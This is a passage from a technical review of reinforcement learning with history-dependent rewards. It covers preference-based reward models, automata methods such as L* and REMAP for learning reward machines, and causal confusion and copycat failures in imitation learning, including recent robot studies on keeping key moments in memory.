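If people judge by peaks and endings, such a model can learn the wrong reward. When somebody prefers a series of discomfort levels 2, 5, 8, 4 to 2, 5, 8, the model can fit that preference only by giving a moment at level 4 a positive reward. An agent trained on this reward would prolong such moments for as long as it could. Most of these studies don't run into this problem because they compare clips of equal length, but for the same reason their data can't show whether people neglect duration.

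Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the formula in two ways. The reward at each step can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and each step has a weight that depends on the whole clip:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₕ*r*ₕ

One reason for the weights was Kahneman's finding that people are very sensitive to remarkable moments. The reward model therefore includes a tendency that Kahneman and colleagues thought could lead people into mistakes. However, the weights only help to fit the comparisons, and the agent receives the unweighted rewards *r* during training.

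The researchers provided the human labels themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. The table shows how well agents performed after training on each of three reward models fitted to the same labels, or on the task's own reward. Robot arm scores are success rates in percent, and the others are on a scale where 100 is expert level.

| Tasks | Markov reward | History-dependent, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Task's own reward |
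|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The first two columns come closest to isolating the effect of history, though the two models also use different kinds of network. Letting earlier steps affect later rewards raised the score by 4 points in the mazes and by 9 in walking and hopping, but lowered it by 4 for the robot arm. The Preference Transformer did better on all three, but it adds weights and a more powerful network at the same time. It also did well when a script supplied the labels by adding up Markov rewards, so its advantage doesn't show that people's judgments depend on history. The scores also measure the agents' behaviour, not how much better a history-dependent model predicts people's choices.

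A simulated one-legged robot gives clearer evidence that history can matter. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach it to do two backflips in a single jump, which requires the reward to depend on the number of rotations. The robot learned this with the Preference Transformer but not with a Markov reward.

More recent studies with human labels have not isolated the effect of history. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar rewards in the task. They may have been responding to the order of events, to something the task's reward left out, or rating inconsistently. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which collected feedback from 50 people while they watched an agent, found that nearly identical behaviour received very different scores at different times. A rater's standards may depend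 on what the agent did earlier, or may simply drift. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore turns each person's scores into comparisons between behaviours from around the same time, and combines different people's results by vote.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road vehicle, along with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Adding the reward learned from this data to the task's own reward raised the vehicle's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. But their model scores a clip as a discounted sum of rewards for single steps, so it cannot be used to test whether history matters. At their listed discount factor of 0.9, the twenty-first step counts 12% as much as the first, whereas the peak-end rule gives extra weight to the end.

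*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the peak-end rule more directly, to interpret the moments when people step in to correct a robot. One hypothesis is that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they intervene. Another, motivated by the peak-end rule, is that they see it reach a high point and then decline. The training procedure alternates between estimating where the high point was and fitting the values to match. The original rule describes how people rate an episode afterwards, whereas the paper applies the idea of a peak to how they value each moment as it happens.

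## Learning what to remember from rewards, preferences and demonstrations

The Preference Transformer lets earlier events affect later rewards, but it doesn't list the distinctions that matter. Methods from automata learning do, by building a finite-state machine from information about particular histories. An agent can then use the machine's state as its memory. The distinctions these methods can find depend on whether they are given rewards, comparisons, scores for whole episodes or only somebody else's behaviour.

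### Angluin's L* algorithm

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by questioning a teacher. The teacher answers membership questions, about whether a particular history meets the condition, and equivalence questions, about whether a complete automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a history that the automaton misclassifies.

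Suppose the office assistant has to learn when a coffee earns a reward. The reward condition is met when the latest event was a coffee that was due. The only events in this example are requests and coffees, because quiet minutes change nothing.

The learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each entry shows whether the history followed by the continuation ends with a reward. At first, the only column is for the empty continuation. The empty history, a single request and a single coffee all end without a reward, so their rows match. The learner proposes a one-state automaton that never gives a reward, and the teacher replies with the counterexample "request, coffee".

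The learner adds this history and its beginnings to the rows. The rows for the empty history and "request" still match, but a coffee earns a reward after "request" and not after the empty history. The learner therefore adds "coffee" as a second column, which splits one state into two. The history "request, coffee" earns a reward straight away, so it becomes a third state.

| History | Reward now? | Reward after one more coffee? |
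|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No | No |
| Request | No | Yes |
| Request, coffee | Yes | No |
| Coffee | No | No |
| Request, request | No | Yes |
| Request, coffee, request | No | Yes |
| Request, coffee, coffee | No | No |

Each of the last four rows matches one of the first three, so the learner can determine which state every event leads to. Its second automaton has three states and is correct. The whole process takes 11 membership questions and two equivalence questions. A version of L* for machines that give a reward at each event needs only two states here.

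The columns are continuations that separate histories, as in the Myhill-Nerode test. Histories with different rows belong to different classes, so the learner never proposes more states than the minimal automaton has. Each counterexample adds at least one state. L* therefore needs at most one equivalence question per class, and the number of membership questions grows polynomially with the number of classes and the length of the longest counterexample.

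### An agent that answers its own questions

A reinforcement learning agent usually has no teacher who knows the correct machine. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) let the agent answer its own questions by acting. For a membership question, it tries to bring about the sequence of events and records the rewards. This can take many attempts if its actions have uncertain effects. If the sequence can never happen, any answer will do, because the agent will never need it. For an equivalence question, the agent uses its current machine to choose actions until it gets a reward the machine doesn't predict. The agent must be able to restart the task and must know in advance how its actions affect the environment.

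In one test, an agent on a grid could find a treasure map and sell it to a jeweller for 60. It could instead earn 25 for hiring a guide, 90 for finding the treasure and 35 for selling the treasure. The agent learned the correct machine in every trial. Over 2,000 moves, an agent that planned with the learned machine scored between 495 and 1,459 on average, depending on how reliable its moves were, while one that moved at random scored about −1,800. These scores exclude the moves the agents spent answering questions.

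Gaon and Brafman combined L* with two standard learning methods, Q-learning and R-max. They proved that the combination finds the best policy in the limit if a finite automaton can recognise the histories that earn rewards and the agent keeps trying every action. In practice, they gave up on a sequence after a fixed number of attempts and recorded it as earning nothing, which can put errors in L*'s table.

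They also tried a method that works in the opposite direction. It starts with a tree that has a separate state for every recorded history and each of its prefixes, then merges states as long as no merged state contains both a history that earned a reward and one that didn't. L* did much better than merging in a game where the agent only pulled levers and could repeat any sequence. In the fruit-picking world, where 40% of moves went the wrong way, the agent could seldom repeat a particular sequence, and merging often did better. But when the reward was for picking fruit after two moves to the right, L* found the best policy and merging did not.

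### What agents without memory did instead

Gaon and Brafman also ran Q-learning and R-max without an automaton. One version of the lever game rewarded the agent for pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. Neither method received any reward. The game always looks the same, so an agent without memory that picks the lever it rates highest pulls the same one every time.

Such an agent occasionally completes the sequence by accident while exploring, and receives the reward when it pulls lever 3. The average reward for lever 3 is therefore above zero, but only because of the pulls that came before. An agent that acts on this average pursues a proxy, as in the earlier examples of merged histories. Acting at random would help. If the agent pulled lever 1 with probability 0.8 and lever 3 with probability 0.2, it would complete the sequence on about 8% of its pulls (0.8⁴ × 0.2), compared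 with 20% for an agent that counts to four.

In the fruit-picking world, neither method found a policy that earned the reward for picking fruit after two moves to the right. On other tasks, the results of Q-learning without memory fluctuated from one test to the next, and Gaon and Brafman were not sure why. One possible cause is that the average rewards shifted with the agent's behaviour, as they do for an assistant whose unfilled orders stay open.

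An agent without memory sometimes did better than the agents that learned automata. It could earn some of the rewards by following a fixed course of action that never required two different actions in the same state, so it didn't need to remember anything. Gaon and Brafman's preliminary tests suggested that this is much less likely in larger worlds.

### The cookie domain

L* finds the smallest machine that predicts the rewards. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) showed that this machine can be a poor memory for choosing actions when the agent sees only part of the world. The paper's main example has three rooms off a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear in either the red or the blue room, at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating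 the cookie and can then press the button again.

The agent can observe that it has just eaten a cookie, so it needs no memory to predict the reward. But when it is in the hallway, it has to remember whether it has pressed the button and which rooms it has checked since. In this example, each of the three purposes of memory requires a different number of states.

| Purpose | States in the machine | What the state records |
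|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a step earned a reward | 1 | Nothing |
| Act as well as possible | 3 | Whether to press the button, try the blue room or go to the red room |
| Predict the next observation and reward | 4 | Whether there is no cookie, one in either room, one in the red room or one in the blue room |

The three-state machine works because the agent can always try the blue room first. If it finds nothing there, the cookie must be in the red room. Searching for such a machine directly would require finding the best policy for every candidate, which Toro Icarte and colleagues consider too much computation. They instead look for a machine whose state, together with the current observation, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does, so the two are a sufficient summary of that history. Such a machine always exists if the agent can reach only finitely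 many belief states and the labels are detailed enough.

Their program doesn't estimate probabilities. It only records which labels have followed each combination of machine state and current label, and it looks for the machine with the lowest value of

sum over all recorded steps of log(number of different labels that have followed this combination)

Suppose the agent has pressed the button, found the blue room empty and returned to the hallway. With a one-state machine, six outcomes can follow the label "hallway". The agent can stay there, enter the yellow room, or enter the red or the blue room, either of which may or may not contain a cookie. With the four-state machine in the state for "cookie in the red room", only four of these are possible. The penalty for the step falls from log 6 (1.79) to log 4 (1.39). The program starts from a random machine and changes one transition at a time,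 and searches again whenever the agent meets a label that the current machine rules out.

Agents with these learned machines came close to the best possible score in the cookie domain and in a second domain, where a symbol in one room shows the agent where to go next. In a third domain, with two keys and two locked doors, an agent that shared its experience across machine states did considerably better than one that didn't.

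Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these agents with four standard deep learning agents, which did better than random play but made little progress in any of the three domains. They plotted the standard agents' best results against the median result for the learned machines, which favoured the standard agents. All four standard agents had some form of memory. One received its last ten observations, the other three had recurrent networks, and all of them received the same labels. The recurrent networks, at least, probably struggled because they didn't learn what to keep, rather than because they lacked room for it.

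The search can miss distinctions that change only how likely each label is. In one example, a force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button switches the force off. The same labels can follow whether the force is on or off, so recording the button press doesn't improve the score the search optimizes. But the best policy depends on whether the force is on, because the agent should turn it off before heading for the cookie.

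### One machine for rewards and another for the world

Wu and colleagues address the same problem by learning both a reward machine and a transition machine, which predicts the next observation. In their locked-toilet example, the transition machine records whether the agent has the key. The agent acts on its current observation and the states of both machines.

The same merging method learns both machines. It starts with a tree of all recorded label sequences and merges two states unless the same view and action produced different results in them. It learns the transition machine first and adds that machine's state to the agent's view before learning the reward machine.

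Suppose an agent earns a reward for entering a locked room. The action "go up" from the corridor earns the reward only if the agent has the key, so a reward machine on its own would have to record whether the agent has it. Once the view includes the state of the transition machine, which tracks the key, the view and the action are enough to predict the reward, and the reward machine needs no memory.

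On a 25 × 25 grid, the full method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. A Q-learning agent that used both learned the best policy. When Wu and colleagues did not add the transition machine's state to the view, the reward machine grew to 15 states with 10,000 recorded runs and to 218 with 1,000. These larger machines still fitted the recorded rewards, but they mixed facts about the building with facts about the objective.

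The method is also fast, taking 3.9 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid where two earlier methods took well over an hour. But it works only in deterministic worlds, so it could not handle the random cookie.

Separating the machines could also help when an objective changes. The assistant could keep the transition machine, because it describes the building, and learn only a new reward machine. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the labels covered the events that the new objective depends on.

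### Comparisons instead of rewards

The methods described so far require a reward for each step or a yes-or-no answer for each history. People often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on either. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes REMAP, a version of L* that replaces membership questions with comparisons. The teacher says which of two sequences is better or that they are equally good.

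REMAP fills the table with symbols because a comparison doesn't give the value of either sequence. In the coffee example, the teacher rates the empty history, a single request and a single coffee as equally good, so all three get the symbol *x*. The history "request, coffee" is better, so it gets a new symbol *y*, with the constraint *y* > *x*. The learner can then compare rows and split states exactly as L* does, without knowing the values of *x* and *y*. When it needs a complete machine, a constraint solver picks values that satisfy the constraints. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, *x* must be 0 and *y* must be 1.

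A counterexample now either leads to a new state or fixes the value of a symbol. With *n* states and *v* possible values, REMAP therefore needs at most *n* + *v* − 1 equivalence questions, which is four for the coffee example. It needs more comparisons than L* needs membership questions, because it has to sort the sequences from worst to best. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, the number of comparisons for *N* sequences was close to 0.21 × *N* × ln *N*. On that trend, 1,000 sequences would take about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would need 1,000 direct answers.

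Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 grid tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail or collecting materials to build tools. REMAP always found the correct machine when the teacher could check a proposed machine completely. When the teacher checked only a random sample of sequences, its chance of finding the correct machine approached 1 as the sample grew.

The teacher in these tests was a program that never contradicted itself. A person who gave inconsistent answers could leave the solver with constraints that no values satisfy. The teacher also gave the correct value of every counterexample, so the method doesn't rely on comparisons alone.

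REMAP's teacher also compares sequences differently from the way people usually do, because it considers only the reward at the end of each one. By that standard, "request, coffee, request" and a single unrequested coffee are equally good, because neither ends with a reward. Somebody judging the whole morning would probably prefer the first, in which the assistant filled an order. To use REMAP with people, a designer would have to explain this unusual criterion to them or change the method to fit the way people judge sequences.

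### Scores for whole episodes

Early, Bewley and colleagues, in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), start from a single score for each complete run. They assume that the person who gives the score carries some hidden state *h* from step to step. It could be a fact about the world that the agent's view leaves out, or it could be something psychological, such as a mood that earlier events have affected. The score for a run is

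*G* = sum over steps *t* of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁), where *h*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and the action. The program must learn both the reward function *R* and the rule δ for updating the hidden state, and it adjusts them until the predicted scores match the given ones. It uses a recurrent network for δ.

In one of their tasks, an agent earns 1 for each step it spends in a treasure zone, but only after picking up a key. The agent observes only its position. Suppose that in half of the runs in the data, the agent picks up the key and spends 30 steps in the zone, scoring 30, and in the other half it spends 30 steps there without the key, scoring 0. A Markov reward model must give the same position the same reward with or without the key. Its best fit is 0.5 per step, which predicts a score of 15 for every run. An agent trained on that reward would go straight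 to the treasure and skip the key.

In one of the other tasks, a zone's reward changes from −1 to 1 halfway through the run. In another, a spacecraft has to land, wait 50 steps, then take off again and hover. On average across the five tasks, a network that combined its hidden state with the latest state and action gave the best predictions of both scores and step-by-step rewards.

A total score doesn't show when the reward arrived. A network that stored everything and assigned the full score to the last step would fit the totals perfectly. This may be why a simpler network, which was trained to predict only the total, predicted scores best on two tasks but often assigned poor rewards to individual steps. An agent can learn more easily from a reward that arrives close to the behaviour that earned it.

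Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the learned hidden state. These agents performed as well as agents that had the true hidden state and rewards, and sometimes better. But a script supplied the scores, because experiments with people are costly, and the researchers gave the network a hidden state of two numbers because they already knew two would be enough.

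### What demonstrations can identify

An observer who sees neither rewards nor scores may still learn something from watching an expert. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, assume that the expert's memory is the state *u* of a reward machine. The observer knows which labelled events have occurred and how often the expert takes each action in each state *s* of the world. The expert isn't perfectly consistent but chooses better actions more often:

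P(action *a* | *s*, *u*) is proportional to *e*^*Q*(*s*, *u*, *a*)

*Q* is the long-run value of the action, including a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the expert behaves differently in the same state of the world after two sequences of events, those sequences must lead to different states of the machine. In the office, for example, an expert usually serves after "request" and usually waits after "request, coffee", although the room looks the same, so the observer can conclude that the expert's memory distinguishes the two histories.

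Shehab and colleagues collect all such pairs and use a logic solver to find the smallest machine that keeps every pair apart. They then work out rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal. They prove that the observer never needs to consider sequences longer than

(number of states of the world) × (maximum number of machine states)²

The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. The bound on sequence length is the number of possible combinations of a world state and a state of each machine. A sequence longer than this must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits doesn't change where the sequence ends. Any disagreement between the machines therefore also shows up in a shorter sequence. For an agent that patrols four rooms in order, the bound is 16 × 4², or 256 steps, but sequences of six steps were enough to recover the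 machine.

Even unlimited demonstrations identify the machine only up to an equivalence class, the set of machines that produce the same behaviour in that environment. Suppose one machine rewards the office assistant for filling any open order, and another rewards it only if nobody has cancelled the order. In an office where nobody ever cancels, the two give identical rewards and an expert acts the same way under both, so no demonstration there can distinguish them. Choosing the smallest machine doesn't help either, because both need two states. An assistant that learned the first machine and then moved to an office where people do cancel would still bring them coffee they had cancelled.

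Two machines can also be impossible to tell apart when every relevant event occurs. In one of Shehab and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to arrange blocks in one configuration and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden configuration, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions do not affect its reward, so it moves the blocks at random. An observer who sees only the robot's behaviour cannot distinguish the aftermath of success from the aftermath of failure.

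The true machine has four states, but the solver found a three-state machine that gives both endings the same state. That machine can still account for what the robot did before the ending, because a single large reward on success can replace a reward at every step afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so a single reward of about 100 on success would produce the same behaviour. The smaller machine is sufficient for acting like the expert in this environment, but a judge can't tell from its state whether the task succeeded. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions, some of which differed only in how they numbered the states.

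Real demonstrations are also finite, so two sets of actions can differ by chance. Shehab and colleagues count a pair of sequences as different only when the statistical evidence is strong, and they let the solver break a few of the resulting constraints. They tested this method on a simulated robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. After a million demonstrations, two different machines still fitted equally well.

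They also applied the method to records of thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. The program found a single machine when allowed at most two states. In it, the mice first head for the water and then explore or go home, which agrees with earlier analyses of the behaviour. The machine has to record the visit to the water because an observer can't see thirst. A mouse may not need to remember that it has drunk, since it can feel whether it is thirsty.

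### Labels and teachers

The mice were the only living demonstrators in these experiments, and none of the rewards, comparisons or scores came from people. Every method except Early and colleagues' also depends on labels or observations that somebody defined in advance. For the mice, the researchers chose three labels, for water, home and everywhere else. A machine built from these labels could not have shown that a mouse avoided paths it had already explored. Toro Icarte and colleagues list the choice of labels and errors in detecting them as possible obstacles to using their method.

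A missing label sometimes produces contradictory rewards. If the office assistant has no label for a cancelled order, the sequence "request, coffee" will earn a reward on some days and not on others. No machine that reads only these labels can predict both results. The contradiction doesn't show which event is missing, or even that one is, since the reward might be random. Gaon and Brafman point out that an agent has difficulty telling a random reward from one that depends on the past.

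## Imitation learners that see too much of the past

A robot can work without predefined labels if it takes in raw camera images from the last several seconds or minutes, but the extra detail makes it more likely to base its actions on coincidental details of the past. A language assistant makes a similar mistake when it applies a stored fact about its user where that fact is irrelevant.

Much of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's next action from the kinds of observations it will have when acting on its own. Researchers have repeatedly found that adding earlier observations can improve these predictions but worsen the resulting behaviour.

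### Why extra history can hurt a learner

An ideal planner never loses by seeing more of the past, because it can ignore whatever doesn't matter. A learner must learn from examples what to ignore, and some irrelevant details will fit the examples by accident. Suppose an expert turns left or right in each of ten demonstrations, and the recordings contain 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether there was a shadow on the table. If each detail is like a coin toss, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the expert's turns all ten times, so on average about one of them will. A history twice as long would have twice as many such details, which would double the expected number of matches. With the original 1,000 details, ten more demonstrations would reduce that number to about 0.001.

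The learner's own histories also differ from the expert's, and more demonstrations don't necessarily solve this problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls it covariate shift. The learner's actions take it into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. A long history can make the shift worse, because a mistake stays in the learner's input after the learner has corrected it.

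### The copying failure

Suppose a driver either brakes or drives on at each step, and repeats the previous action on 95 steps out of 100. A rule that always copies the last action is right 95% of the time on recordings of this driver. But a car that follows the rule and starts at a red light never moves, because it keeps copying its own braking and there is no driver to switch actions. If braking is correct on half the steps, the rule is right only 50% of the time.

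Adding a camera may not help. Suppose the camera alone indicates the right action 90% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with what the car did last. When the car has been braking and the camera indicates that it should drive on, the two possibilities have the following weights:

- drive on: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- keep braking: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095

On the driver's recordings, braking is about twice as likely to be right, so a learner that picks the more likely action copies every time. No rule predicts the driver better from these two inputs, and more recordings wouldn't change that. A learner with only the camera would be right 90% of the time, both on the recordings and on the road.

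### Brake lights and copycats

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose camera also shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network can predict the driver well by braking whenever the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. They call such mistakes causal misidentification, and the name "causal confusion" has since become common.

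To test for it, they added the previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks. In the Atari games, a small number on the screen showed the player's previous action. Networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match networks that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the networks that saw it predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored fewer points.

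de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). On the road it had 6.5 collisions on average against 3.4, although these numbers varied widely, and it covered about half the distance.

They try to find out which features cause the expert's actions. With *n* features there are 2^*n* possible sets of causes, so they train a single network to work with any set by randomly hiding features from it. They then compare the sets, either by trying them out and recording the rewards or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different sets lead to different actions.

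Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied imitation learners for which the misleading feature is the expert's previous action. They expect a network to copy that action when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can infer the last one from its observations. In six simulated robot tasks, they gave networks the last two observations and measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. The networks' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. In the hopping task, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the network and 0.0086 for the expert.

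This measure doesn't prove copying, because a network that only smoothed out random variation in the expert's actions would also be easier to predict. However, the networks with the most predictable actions tended to earn the least reward compared with the expert, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal summary, and train the first to make this difficult. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove useful information, because the next action is usually the same. They therefore also give the second network the correct next action, so that the first learns to remove only the information about the previous action that can't be inferred from the next one.

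Ordinary driving data make copying hard to detect, because a car's future motion mostly continues its past motion. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) therefore pair one second of a car's recorded motion with several destinations, which may require turning, changing lanes or going straight. A planner that only extends the car's past path cannot reach them all.

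### Is the cause confounding or feedback?

In statistics, a confounder is a factor that influences two things and so creates a misleading association between them. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder because these affect both what the learner sees now and what the expert does next.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that the learner can observe the previous state and action in these experiments, so nothing is hidden. With unlimited data covering every situation, behavioural cloning would find the right rule. They attribute the failure to feedback combined with either limited data or a network that cannot represent the expert's rule. The learner relies on its last action, makes a mistake, and then takes that mistake as input.

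Spencer and colleagues distinguish problems by how much these errors can compound. If the network can represent the expert's rule exactly, enough data removes the errors. If it can't, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, so an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps could lead to 10 mistakes instead of the 0.1 expected without compounding. In intermediate cases, the network is imperfect but the expert sometimes visits every state the learner will reach. If the learner visits no state more than five times as often as the expert does, the limit in the same example is 0.5 mistakes. For these cases, the researchers propose using a simulator and the existing demonstrations to correct for the shift.

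They accept that a hidden factor would cause failure even with unlimited data. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in a game with five levers, where the same lever is right throughout an episode. The expert knows which and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but sees a noisy signal after each pull.

Suppose the expert pulls the right lever 90% of the time and the signal is correct 80% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and sees a signal that the lever was wrong. This signal is four times as likely after a wrong pull as after a right one, so the odds that this lever is right rather than any particular other one should fall to a quarter. But a learner trained only on the expert's records treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. The expert pulls the right lever 36 times as often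 as any particular wrong one (0.9 against 0.025), so the learner's odds rise by a factor of 36/4, or 9, and it becomes more confident in the lever despite the signal.

If the signal is correct 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 36/99, or about 0.36, so the learner tries another lever. Swamy and colleagues found equally sharp changes in simulations of 2,000 steps. At some noise levels the learner matched the expert, but at slightly different ones it kept repeating its first choice and was right in one episode out of five. A learner trained on its own runs matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. In simulated control tasks, history helped learners trained on their own runs and hurt those trained only on demonstrations.

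The two explanations therefore apply to different cases. If the camera clearly shows everything the driver reacts to, more varied recordings can correct a reliance on the brake light. If the driver knows something that the camera shows poorly or not at all, the driver's past actions are evidence of it in the recordings, but past actions stop being evidence once the learner chooses them.

A different correction is needed when a factor is hidden from the expert as well as the learner. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline prices. Experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, but operating costs that they can't see also change the recorded price. A learner that predicts prices from recent history mixes the cost changes into the experts' rule.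 If cost changes more than *k* steps apart are independent, the paper's method can separate the two by looking for a rule whose errors cannot be predicted from anything that happened at least *k* steps ago. It assumes that the hidden costs simply add to the price and that *k* has a known upper limit. The larger *k* is, the less the older history helps predict the present.

### Robots that keep only key moments

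Robot researchers cannot always avoid the problem by removing history, because some tasks require it. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl that could already contain some, and then press a button. In another task, the robot searched six drawers for keys.

They attribute most failures to demonstrations that cover too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, and human operators mostly record near-perfect runs. If a robot misses its first scoop, its history is unlike those in the demonstrations, even though the number of handfuls in the bowl hasn't changed.

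One of their tests shows that training a network to track the right fact can make it perform worse. A simulated robot had to type a seven-digit password, and the researchers trained its network to report how many buttons it had pressed. The reports became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%. The share of digits that the robot typed correctly also fell, from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to infer the count from clues that were reliable only in the demonstrations.

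Their method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), gives the robot its current images and a few images from key moments. About once a second, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the robot's images, such as whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl. The robot keeps an image from each moment when the answer changes to yes. Runs that differ only in failed attempts then give the robot much more similar inputs.

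The table shows success rates in percent, except that the puzzle scores include partial credit. "Plain history" means four or five past images, taken at regular intervals. The next column adds training to predict the robot's past actions, a method from Torne and colleagues (2025).

| Task | Current images only | Plain history | History with past-action prediction | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
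| Search drawers for keys | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Sobol Mark and colleagues describe the average of 53.6% as nearly 70% higher than the 31.8% for past-action prediction, a difference of 22 percentage points. There were few trials. The 33.3% in the drawer search represents 6 successes in 18 attempts, and each of the two best methods completed the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 attempts.

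Plain history was worse than no history in two of the four tasks. The robot sometimes made a dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration. But as the researchers added more demonstrations of the mug task, plain history eventually did as well as key moments.

In simulation, plain history was less harmful, partly because the network predicted 50 actions at a time. When the researchers reduced this to 10, the network became much worse at keeping track of progress on its own runs. This may be because copying works less well over longer sequences. In the driving example, if changes come at random, the chance that the driver makes no change in the next 50 steps is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so repeating the last action predicts the whole sequence poorly.

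### Longer history with enough data

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology challenge the view that plain history is fragile. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies, which are networks that refine random noise step by step into a sequence of actions. They varied the length of history, the number of demonstrations and the network's design in five simulated tasks.

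Two tasks required memory. In both, the robot had to move a block from the left or right side to the centre, withdraw to a neutral position, and then return the block to its original side. It pushed the block in one task and grasped it in the other. With only 24 demonstrations of pushing, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones, even though a short history cannot show where the block started, but they did better with 48 or 96. Grasping needed only 12 demonstrations, perhaps because a slightly misplaced grip still holds the block.

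Policies with long histories failed mainly because they had not learned to push the block well enough, rather than because they remembered poorly. Those that managed to move the block to the centre and back usually returned it to the correct side.

The network's design also mattered. The best design used cross-attention, which lets the network weigh each past step separately. A common alternative, which joins all the steps into one long input, did worse with long histories and few demonstrations, but caught up as the data grew. A transformer-based design from earlier work, which Torne and colleagues also used, failed in many of the simulated tasks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this design may explain some of the earlier pessimism about using history.

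They also tried the marshmallow task on their own robot. With 100 demonstrations and the last 92 observations, plain history had a high success rate over 20 trials. All three network designs did about equally well, so the design cannot explain why plain history succeeded here but failed for Sobol Mark and colleagues, who used 250 demonstrations.

These results are limited because each comes from a single training run. In the simulated tasks, the researchers also tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best score. This somewhat inflates every policy's score and could favour policies whose performance fluctuates most.

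*WorldToken*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), shows how prediction and performance can diverge as the history grows. The table averages two training runs on 23 simulated kitchen tasks.

| Steps of history | Error in predicting expert actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 47.2% |
| 2 | 0.148 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 0.138 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.132 | 48.3% |

Prediction error keeps falling as the history gets longer, but success is highest at five steps. Success drops only slightly at ten steps, which is stronger evidence of diminishing returns than of harm. Still, a designer who chose the history length by prediction error alone would choose the wrong one here.

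### Summaries learned in advance

*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models only during training. These models mark which moments and which parts of the images matter, and a smaller network learns to compress the history into a summary from which a decoder can reconstruct the marked parts. The robot then acts on a few recent summaries and its own joint positions.

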